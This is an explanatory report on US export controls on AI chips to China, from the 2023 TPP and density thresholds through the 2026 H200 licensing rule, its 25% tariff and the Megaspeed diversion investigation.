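In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the transfer rate from the test, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself. This brought the A800, at 4,992, and the H800, at about 15,800, under the controls. BIS wrote in one reply to commenters that it was keeping the transfer rate, but the new text of 3A090 doesn't contain it, and a BIS summary lists it as removed.

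The rule also introduced performance density, which is TPP per square millimetre of die (the piece of silicon itself), counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. Officials said the density threshold would capture the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily, but the arithmetic shows that removing the transfer-rate criterion had already captured both chips.

BIS added the density threshold to prevent a different workaround. It worried that Chinese companies would buy a larger number of smaller data-centre chips that together matched the restricted ones. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,800 ÷ 814, or 19.4. If a manufacturer cut the design into four, each quarter would have a TPP of about 3,950, which is under 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4 because its area would also be a quarter of the original. The 2023 rule controls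 any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. To get the TPP below 1,600, the manufacturer would have to cut the H100 into ten, and the buyer would have to connect all ten chips to match one H100.

For data-centre chips going to China, the rule worked like this:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
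| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notice to BIS |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notice to BIS |
| Anything lower | | None under this entry |

The notice procedure resembles the one Congress set up for computers in 1997, but officials have 25 days to object instead of ten. An exporter has to notify BIS only before the first shipment under a purchase order, and cannot use the procedure for a military buyer.

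Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres are left off the list if their TPP is below 4,800, and qualify for the notice procedure if it is above that. This keeps most gaming cards out of the system, but it also means that two chips with the same specifications can have different legal status because of how their makers market them. *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), a submission by experts at the Center for a New American Security, called the problem of distinguishing data-centre chips from other chips "to some extent intractable".

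In the 2023 text, BIS also introduced the present TPP formula, which counts multiply-accumulates instead of the "operations" in the 2022 text. Exporters had complained that the industry had no consistent definition of that word.

The same rule extended the licence requirement beyond China to several dozen other countries, because Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. Companies in most of those countries could expect approval unless their parent company was in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

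### How the H20 fitted under the new lines

NVIDIA's next chip for China was the H20. It performs about 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold. It uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100, with much of its arithmetic hardware disabled, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold. NVIDIA could therefore sell it in China without a licence or a notice.

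If NVIDIA had put the same performance on a die half the size, the density would have been 5.8 and every new order from China would have needed a notice. A density limit stops manufacturers from splitting up a powerful chip, but it also gives them a reason to leave silicon idle.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit operations per second | 989 trillion | 148 trillion |
| TPP | About 15,800 | About 2,370 |
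| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Links to other chips (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 900 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 3,350 | 4,000 |

Since the transfer rate no longer counted toward the threshold, NVIDIA gave the H20 the full link speed it had cut from the H800 and instead reduced the chip's arithmetic performance, which did count. The H20 is much weaker than the H800 for training, and it takes almost seven H20s to match the arithmetic performance of one H100.

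Memory speed matters more for running a language model than for training it. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the parameters in use from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes per second, or the whole model about 48 times, so it can write up to 48 tokens per second for a single user. An H20 can write up to 57, although it has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed.

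The H20's advantage shrinks and then reverses as it serves more people at once, because a chip can read the parameters once for the whole batch but has to do more arithmetic for each added user. On the same assumptions, and with 8-bit arithmetic, the H20 reaches its computing limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at nearly 300. A company with heavy traffic would still prefer H100s. But the H20 was a strong chip for its price, and it became more valuable as "reasoning" models such as R1 grew popular. These models write long chains of working before they answer, which shifts a good deal of the computing from training to use.

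A test built on TPP, which ignores memory, could not register what the H20 was good at.

### Limits on memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) entered the control list in December 2024, listed separately from processors. HBM is a stack of fast memory chips placed right beside the processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) explained that a processor cannot reach its full speed without sufficiently fast memory, and that China's own AI chips depended on imported HBM.

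The new entry, 3A090.c, covers memory stacks with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM3-generation stack, the kind the H100 uses, moves about 819 gigabytes per second from a footprint of roughly 110 square millimetres, so its density is about 7.4. BIS again divided by area to stop chip makers from avoiding the limit by using more, smaller stacks.

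Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the threshold, so in practice the entry controls HBM as a category, although it is written as a number. Of the chip controls, it is the closest to the NSG's rule for D-T generators. The threshold separates HBM from ordinary memory and prevents a manufacturer from escaping the control by renaming the product or departing from the industry standard. Nobody can sell a stack at 1.9, just under the threshold, to customers who need HBM, because it would be too slow for their work.

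The entry excludes memory already packaged with a processor, on the reasoning that controls on the finished chip are sufficient. But the H20 was not controlled, so a Chinese company that could no longer import HBM separately could still import 96 gigabytes of it inside each H20.

### Chips made to order

A Chinese company can also design its own AI chip and pay a foreign foundry, or contract chipmaker, to produce it. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also manufactures NVIDIA's chips. US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei, but another Chinese firm had apparently placed the order.

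A foundry in this position has trouble applying TPP because it receives only a design and has to take the customer's word for what the finished chip will do. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) rule on due diligence, which took effect on 16 January 2025, a foundry must now presume that an advanced logic chip belongs under 3A090.a, the strictest part of the entry, and that its designer intends it for data centres, unless one of several exceptions applies.

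The presumption does not apply to chips from designers that BIS has approved or authorised. It also does not apply if a trusted company packages the chip and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The H100 has 80 billion. The limit rises in later years for chips without HBM.

Transistor count is a cruder measure than TPP because it doesn't reflect what the transistors do. A large phone processor could exceed the limit and still be useless for training. But the foundry can estimate the count without trusting the customer, by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process fits into each square millimetre, both of which the foundry knows better than anyone.

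In November 2026 BIS narrowed these exceptions. According to Morrison Foerster, a foundry handling a chip from a designer without approved or authorised status now has fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based.

### The H20 letter and its reversal

BIS restricted the H20 without first publishing a new rule. On 9 April 2025, the government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, according to a stock market filing the company made that month. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

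BIS had given itself this power in the October 2022 rule, which lets it notify a company individually that it needs a licence where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of such use. The method is fast and avoids giving chip designers new published limits to design around. It is also less fair to companies that have to guess at a policy they can't read. The limits became public anyway that month, when the press reported that Intel had told its Chinese customers they were 1,400 gigabytes per second for memory, 1,100 for links and 1,700 for the two combined. The H20's memory bandwidth was nearly three times the memory limit.

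With separate limits on memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth, a designer can keep each just below its own limit. A limit on their sum forces a trade-off, because once a chip reaches it, any further increase in memory bandwidth requires an equal cut in interconnect bandwidth.

NVIDIA warned that the licence requirement could cost it up to $5.5 billion in unsold stock and commitments to suppliers. In July 2025 it announced that the government had promised to grant licences, though the requirement stayed in place. The government issued the first licences in August, under an arrangement that would give it 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

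Within three years, each measure had answered a particular product or supply route:

| Date | Measure | What it answered |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Score of 4,800 together with a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second | A100 and H100 |
| October 2023 | Transfer rate removed, performance density added | A800 and H800, and groups of smaller chips |
| December 2024 | Limit on the bandwidth density of HBM | Imported memory for Chinese AI chips |
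| January 2025 | Presumption that foundry-made advanced chips need a licence | Chinese designs made abroad, as in Huawei's processor |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement by letter, based on bandwidth | H20 |

### How US rules reach chips made abroad

NVIDIA designs its chips in California, but a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Shanghai need never enter the United States. US law reaches it through the foreign direct product rule, which makes certain goods produced abroad subject to US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security added a version for advanced computing in October 2022. It applies when the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

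1. Does the product meet the technical description in 3A090, or is it a computer containing such a chip?
2. Is it the direct product of specified US technology or software, or of a factory whose essential equipment is?
3. Does the seller know, or have reason to know, that it is going to a covered destination?

In 2022 the rule covered exports to China. A January 2025 rule extended it worldwide, and Morrison Foerster note that BIS kept the worldwide scope when it rescinded most of the January 2025 rule in November 2026.

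The technology condition is usually met. American machines are so common in chip factories that the Bureau of Industry and Security, in its December 2024 rule on chipmaking equipment, presumed that any integrated circuit had passed through at least one of them. Allen and Goldston conclude that practically every chip in the world counts as American under that rule.

Neutron generators don't need an arrangement like this, because France and the other main suppliers control them under the shared NSG entry. BIS described its 2022 chip control as unilateral and promised to replace it with a multilateral one if an international group adopted the control. A year later, BIS was planning to submit the entry to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which works by consensus and includes Russia.

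After a reported deal with the United States in early 2023, Japan and the Netherlands introduced export controls that year on machines for making chips, rather than on AI chips. Their cooperation on these machines matters a great deal because the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. The United States still relies mainly on the foreign direct product rule to control AI chips themselves.

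BIS has also used the rule to encourage allies to adopt their own controls. In December 2024 it extended US authority over foreign-made chipmaking machines, but largely exempted a list of partner countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, that could impose such controls themselves. Allies that do so keep their companies out of the US licensing system.

Acting unilaterally, BIS rewrote its chip test in a year, while the NSG took about four years to add D-D generators. But unilateral controls depend on American technology staying indispensable. An American official told Reuters after the October 2022 rule that such controls would lose their effect over time unless other countries joined, and Allen and Goldston take the same view.

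### The dispute over moving thresholds

Critics argue that designers can use a published threshold as a target, so BIS is always regulating last year's product. The record from 2022 to 2025 supports them. NVIDIA had the A800 on sale within about a month of the first test, and later built the H20 to within 1.3% of a threshold in the second.

The CNAS experts raise a deeper problem that better thresholds would not solve. BIS wants to restrict many military and surveillance uses, which need very different amounts of computing. Training a leading general-purpose model takes thousands or tens of thousands of controlled chips, enough that officials have some chance of noticing. A specialised model for recognising images or steering a robot may take tens or hundreds, and a developer could train some of these on uncontrolled gaming chips. Goodman and colleagues found the same problem with computers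 in 1995.

Defenders reply that the modified chips are still weaker than the originals. Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight quoted in ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List*, called the A800 a significant step down for data centres that use thousands of chips. Defenders also regard revising the thresholds as routine. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in 2023 that it would keep reviewing the controls and that some of the numbers might need to change. Some companies had asked for more time before the 2022 rule took effect, and BIS answered that a six-month delay would have allowed Chinese buyers to stockpile.

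The defence is stronger for the H20 than for the H800. Engineers can work around the H800's slow link by scheduling carefully, as DeepSeek did, and can reuse the software for every later model. Software can't make up for the H20's lower arithmetic speed, so a company that wants to train on H20s has to buy, house, power and connect almost seven times as many chips as it would with H100s. However, the 2023 test didn't account for the growing importance of running models as well as training them.

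Revising a threshold also doesn't remove the chips already sold. The October 2023 rule took effect in November, so NVIDIA could sell A800s in China for about a year, and the buyers kept them. Allen and Goldston report that DeepSeek trained an earlier model on A100s that it had reportedly stockpiled before the first rule. Neutron tubes wear out and their owners have to apply for replacements, but H800s can go on training models for years after a new rule blocks further sales.

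The US government has kept the 4,800 threshold where it was in 2022, unlike the computer thresholds of the 1990s, and this difference favours defenders of hardware thresholds. At the pace Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, the best chips of late 2026 are about seven times as fast as those of 2022, and the gap between them and what a Chinese company can buy without a licence has widened without any new rule.

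The same growth will push ordinary products past the threshold, as it did with desktop computers. BIS prepared for this in 2023 by exempting chips that are not for data centres, but only up to a TPP of 4,800. Above that, a gaming card going to China needs at least a notice, and each generation will include more such cards.

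## The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China

Between 2022 and 2025, BIS used thresholds to decide which chips to keep out of China. In January 2026, it added ceilings below which it will consider licensing a chip for export there. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Federal Register, 2026). BIS used to presume it would refuse a licence for any such chip on the control list, but it now considers applications case by case if the exporter meets a set of conditions. A chip that reaches either ceiling still faces a presumption of refusal.

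The rule carried out a promise President Trump had made a month earlier. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025), Trump agreed to let NVIDIA ship its H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, to "approved customers" in exchange for a 25% surcharge.

### Testing three chips against the ceiling

The rule names two chips that fit under the ceiling, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The table compares them with the B200, from NVIDIA's next generation, using the makers' advertised speeds.

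| Chip | Dense 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 989 trillion | About 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| MI325X | 1,307 trillion | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| B200 | 2,250 trillion | 36,000 | About 8,000 | No, it is over both limits |

The MI325X is less than 1% below the TPP ceiling. BIS probably set the ceiling just above that chip on purpose, much as it had set the 2022 threshold just below the A100. The H200 is well below the ceiling, but its TPP is still almost seven times that of the H20, which China could buy before.

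NVIDIA could escape the controls under the 2022 test by cutting one of two specifications. The 2026 rule gives easier treatment only to chips that stay below both of its limits, one of which is now on memory bandwidth, the H20's strong point.

A manufacturer could still try to design a new chip for China with a TPP of 20,999, but according to the rule's summary, only chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule qualify. The binding text omits that requirement, though one of its conditions ties exports to a chip's American sales, and a chip made only for China would have none.

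### The conditions

Three of the conditions concern the exporter's business in the United States.

The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any US customer's order for use in the United States. The certification covers all of the exporter's advanced chips, so it also applies to a Texas company waiting for B200s. The rule allows for "normal lead times", so if customers normally wait six months for a chip, a six-month wait does not count as a delay.

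The exporter must also certify that making chips for China will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise have produced similar or better chips for American users. Such diversion is a real possibility because TSMC makes the H200 and the B200 on closely related processes. But the certification is hard for officials to check because it depends on what TSMC would have made instead.

**A cap of 50%.** Exports of a chip to China and Macau can be at most half of what the company has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The count starts with the chip's first commercial shipment and ends on the date of the application. If a company has shipped 800,000 of a chip in the United States, it can send 400,000 to China. The allowance stops growing once American buyers move on to a newer model. (The binding text measures the cap in aggregate TPP and the introduction measures it in shipments,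 but for a single model the two give the same answer.)

The NSG guidelines have nothing like these three conditions. A government that licenses a D-T generator is concerned with what the buyer will do with it, and has no reason to check whether American oil companies have enough neutron tubes. With AI chips, BIS also wants the United States to keep more computing power than China.

Other conditions concern the buyer.

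Under the rule, the chips must not be for a military or military-intelligence user, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. The end-use statement for a neutron generator is similar. The rule uses BIS's definition of a military user and does not mention the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which later became a point of dispute.

The buyer must describe how it will keep prohibited users from reaching the chips over the internet. The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended cloud customers that are located, or have a parent company, in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. For a Chinese cloud company, the list could include nearly every customer.

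If the buyer rents out computing power, neither it nor its cloud customers may share the parameters of a model trained on the chips with any user who isn't named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a cloud company such as Alibaba from training a model on licensed H200s and then publishing it for anyone to download, as Chinese AI companies often do.

**Physical security.** The exporter must describe how the buyer will protect the chips at its site.

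The last condition is **testing before export**. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must confirm that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and speed of links to other chips are no higher than the application states. The laboratory can test a sample from each batch, and it cannot have a financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. The testing must take place in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to be shipped there before they go to China. An application to send them directly from Taiwan would still face a presumption of denial.

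Only the two ceilings and the laboratory test depend on the hardware, and they are by far the easiest to verify. A test in California can show that a crate contains H200s and not B200s, but BIS has to rely on promises from a buyer in China about who will be using them a year later, and those promises are much harder to enforce.

The rule resembles neutron generator licensing more than the earlier chip rules did, because officials now weigh the buyer and the use. The scale is very different, though. BIS expected only about 100 more applications a year, but one application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

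### The 25% payment

The US government had arranged to take a 15% share for the H20. For the H200, it raised that share to 25% and collected it as a tariff. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains that the tariff applies when the chips enter the United States on their way to China.

This roundabout method has a legal purpose. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exported goods because it was based on the cargo's value and so was not a fee for a service. A payment of 25% of a chip's value looks even less like a fee. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which underlies BIS's licensing powers, also bars the government from charging for licence applications. But the Constitution does allow tariffs on imports. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's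 coveted H200*, the chips have to pass through US territory so that the government can take its share legally.

A critic could argue that a tariff on chips that are only passing through the United States is in effect an export tax. The government could reply that it charges the tariff on entry, like any other. The companies that pay the tariff are the obvious plaintiffs, but they have little reason to sue. NVIDIA had lobbied for months for permission to make these sales, and a ruling that struck down the tariff might also end the arrangement.

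The payment also gives the government a financial interest in approving exports that it is supposed to judge on security grounds. BIS has no such interest when it reviews an application to export a neutron generator.

### What happened to the sales

The US and Chinese governments both approved sales early in 2026, but almost no chips shipped. In January, Beijing cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports, sources say*. A month later, a Commerce Department official told Congress that NVIDIA hadn't sold any to China, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported. By May, the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies, but TNW's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported that orders had been booked and the chips were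 "not moving". On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, described exports so far as "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

By then the main obstacle was Beijing. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that Chinese officials told companies in July they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, but wanted them to use Chinese chips first for running models. It also cites an estimate that Beijing's approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Beijing had earlier cleared 400,000. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the Chinese government set up its own import licence, so an H200 now needed permission from both governments. Sending the chips through the United States let Washington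 collect its tariff, but according to Engadget it also made Beijing worry about hidden vulnerabilities in them.

The first sizeable deliveries came in August. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, and Beijing wanted them to stay in Hong Kong, according to TNW's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. In early November, two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland.

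The estimate of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's accounts. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. If those sales had included 600,000 chips, each would have cost only $4,000. A year earlier, an eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan in China, or a little under $40,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 60,000 chips, which fits the reports that several companies received about 10,000 each. NVIDIA may not have counted most of the Hong Kong stock as sold in that quarter, or the estimate may be too high.

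On 17 November NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The company's forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 includes no such sales. As of December 2026, the rule still allows sales to China case by case, but NVIDIA, the best-known supplier, has stopped making them.

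### The dispute over the licences

Two days after Kress's announcement, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that companies asked to send 3.4 million chips and that BIS approved 879,868 between December 2025 and May 2026. If these were all H200s and MI325Xs, the 50% cap would require companies to sell about 1.76 million in the United States before they could ship all the approved chips.

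Four of the approved buyers were on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, together 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called the share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. The Pentagon added some of the companies to its list only after BIS had approved their licences, which weakens the criticism in those cases.

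The records also show, according to the committee, that every application from NVIDIA and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low. A rating that is the same on every application does little to help officials identify risky sales. The committee also says that some of NVIDIA's applications named two buyers that its chairman, Brian Mast, suspects of being fronts for smugglers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

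BIS replied that several government agencies take part in these decisions, and NVIDIA said its approvals came with strict conditions and took more than half a year. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, pointed out that BIS had approved only about a quarter of the chips companies asked for. A low approval rate is some evidence of restraint, but companies may ask for more chips than they need if they expect BIS to approve only part of a request.

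### Dependence or extra computing power?

Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers who use American chips will keep depending on them. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive until November 2026, said in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The argument has some merit because developers build their software around a particular maker's chips, and switching is expensive. Beijing seems to take it seriously, since it has limited H200 imports partly because it worries about depending on US technology. Export controls have also left a gap in the market for Chinese chipmakers to fill. China's share of NVIDIA's revenue fell from more than 20% before the controls to about 5% by May 2026, according to TNW.

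Opponents reply that the chips give China computing power it can't yet produce for itself. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that Mast told a House hearing in January 2026 that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if NVIDIA could sell its chips there freely. The expert witnesses did not think China was about to take the lead, but they also warned that more American chips could strengthen its AI and its military. *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, argues that even small sales are a serious risk.

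Even the small deliveries of 2026 were large compared with the clusters used for some well-known training runs. Tencent's 10,000 H200s would make nearly five clusters the size of the one DeepSeek used to train V3, which ran on H800s with about the same arithmetic speed as H200s. The 879,868 approved chips would make about 430 such clusters.

Much of the disagreement is about foreign availability, and the evidence on that favours the opponents. Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* reports that Kessler told Congress Huawei could produce at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. In six months, BIS approved more than four times that many American chips. The estimate is a year old, but even if Huawei's output had tripled in 2026, it would still be well short of the number approved. The comparison also counts every chip equally, even though the H200 has capabilities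 that Chinese chips haven't matched.

A report by the House Select Committee on China finds that the country has some of the world's best AI engineers but can't manufacture leading AI chips in the numbers or at the quality it needs, and it blames weak chipmaking equipment. Poorer machines lower a factory's yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work, so the factory has to process more wafers to get the same number of working chips. China can't quickly fix this by spending more on chip design.

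Prices in China also suggest that Huawei cannot supply enough chips of similar quality. By the end of October 2026, sellers were offering an eight-chip H200 server for more than 6 million yuan, three times the price of a year earlier, which buyers would have little reason to pay if Huawei could meet their needs. Foreign availability is therefore low for the H200, as it is for D-T tubes, though the reason here is China's weak equipment rather than a control list that all the main suppliers share.

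The argument about dependence is also weak because Beijing decides how many chips come in. Under its July instructions, companies would use American chips for training, where Chinese ones are weakest, and Chinese chips for much of the rest. China would get the computing power it lacks while still guaranteeing Huawei a market. Unrestricted US sales can't create dependence if the Chinese government only lets companies buy what they can't get at home.

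Chinese companies can also buy weaker American products outside the H200 arrangement. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of NVIDIA's export-compliant RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. If each card has a TPP of 2,400, half the main licensing threshold, three million would total 7.2 billion TPP, as much as about 450,000 H200s. They would be less useful than H200s for training a large model, but they could run a great many models, and the 50% cap on H200s would not apply to them.

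## Diverted chips and end-use checks: the Megaspeed case

The H200 licences cover chips that sellers openly send to China. US officials suspect that other chips get there without a licence, through companies in third countries. The best-known suspect is Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that the Commerce Department has been investigating since 2024. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly proved that it sent any chips to China.

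### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed rents out computing power. Its website lists two data centres and offers NVIDIA's H100 and GB200 servers for work such as machine learning and film effects. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, describes the company as the sort of fast-growing start-up that Singapore has been keen to attract. It split off from 7Road, a Chinese video game company, in 2023.

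The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of NVIDIA's products. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation citing Malaysian trade records, which show that the company imported at least 17,544 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips in November 2025, worth about $787 million, or about $45,000 each. If each chip has the same TPP as a B200, 36,000, the shipments total about 630 million TPP, more than 50 times the data centre limit in the November 2026 rule.

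NVIDIA says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, five months before those imports, and that the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send parts and replacements. Its other statements are hard to reconcile with this. In mid-November 2025, it told Bloomberg it had asked the government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and been told no. Around August 2026, its general counsel, Tim Teter, reportedly told a White House official that NVIDIA had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity. Megaspeed may have bought the imported GB300s from another company, since server makers also sell NVIDIA's chips inside their own machines.

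NVIDIA also gave US officials a count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through these hardware partners. Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 too low. NVIDIA had said its inventory checks found everything where it should be. In December 2025 it said it had checked more warehouses that held the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips were there. NVIDIA told Washington it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

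Officials who rely on the manufacturer's records can't look for chips missing from them. But neither a wrong count nor an import into Malaysia means that 50,000 chips went to China.

### Who says what

According to AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), Megaspeed is mainly suspected of helping to move NVIDIA's most powerful technology to China in breach of US rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports of this. CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him* (2026) reports that Bessent blames Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not banning the exports. US officials also believe that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, is a Chinese intelligence asset, which China denies.

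Sending controlled chips to China without a licence is illegal, but renting a Chinese customer remote access to chips in Malaysia was generally legal before the November 2026 rule. Chinese names in Megaspeed's customer records would therefore not prove smuggling.

According to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026), investigators noticed suspicious activity and opened a case in 2024. In May 2025, they asked NVIDIA for its sales records. In June, agents from the Bureau of Industry and Security carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement gives no result for the check and announces no charges against Megaspeed.

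Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a December 2025 statement quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), the company said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and NVIDIA had inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers. NVIDIA has said that the claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". BIS has not publicly confirmed either account, and a criminal investigation continued after the check, which suggests that US officials still had questions.

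Singapore's home affairs ministry says it did not investigate Alice Huang over alleged ties to China. Singaporean authorities have confirmed a separate investigation into Megaspeed for corporate fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers, according to the same report. The Megaspeed investigation could be relevant to export controls, because a supplier relies on what the buyer tells it about who will use the chips.

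On 23 November 2026, BIS moved to add Megaspeed and related companies to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a US licence for goods other buyers may get without one. Revell (2026), in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, reports that the decision bars the company from US semiconductors. It covers seven businesses in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand and applies to everything under US export rules, and licence applications will be refused by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes BIS's reason, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion; BIS did not say that diversion had happened.

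| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| BIS inspected Megaspeed in June 2025 | Established by the US government's statement |
| The Justice Department is running a criminal investigation | Established by the same statement |
| Megaspeed imported 17,544 GB300s after NVIDIA's ban | Reported by Bloomberg from trade records |
| NVIDIA's count was 50,000 chips short | Reported by Bloomberg |
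| Megaspeed sent chips to China | Alleged, denied by Megaspeed and not proved |
| Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence | Alleged by US officials and denied by China |

The Entity List is a faster tool than prosecution because BIS can act on a risk without having to prove a crime, yet 17 months passed between the inspection and the listing. If BIS had listed Megaspeed in the summer of 2025, the GB300 shipments that November would probably have needed a licence. The delay was shorter than in the Weatherford case, but newer chips soon overtake existing ones, so 17 months covers much of the period in which a chip is most valuable.

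### The resignation and return of NVIDIA's chief executive

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, bought about $2 billion of NVIDIA chips, according to a New York Times report in October 2025. The report said the US Commerce Department was investigating whether the company had helped Chinese customers evade export controls. Megaspeed said it complied with the law, and NVIDIA said its own checks had found no evidence of diversion. A hardware threshold determines which chips need a license, but regulators need end-use checks to establish where the chips are and who is using them.

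The board unanimously reinstated Huang on 23 November, 11 days after his resignation (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). It had rejected an offer to return only days earlier. President Trump had called for the reinstatement and took credit for it (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Trump also said that, according to the attorney general, the government had nothing to suggest Huang had broken the law, but several congressional investigations remain open.

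Jensen Huang spoke to House investigators on 1 December. In his opening statement, published in CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026), he denied sharing confidential information with Alice Huang. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* that he also said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

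The committee's Republicans gave a more hostile summary. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways from Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang could not recall how many chips NVIDIA had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company or why it had stopped the sales. He acknowledged reports of chip smuggling and did not deny them. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

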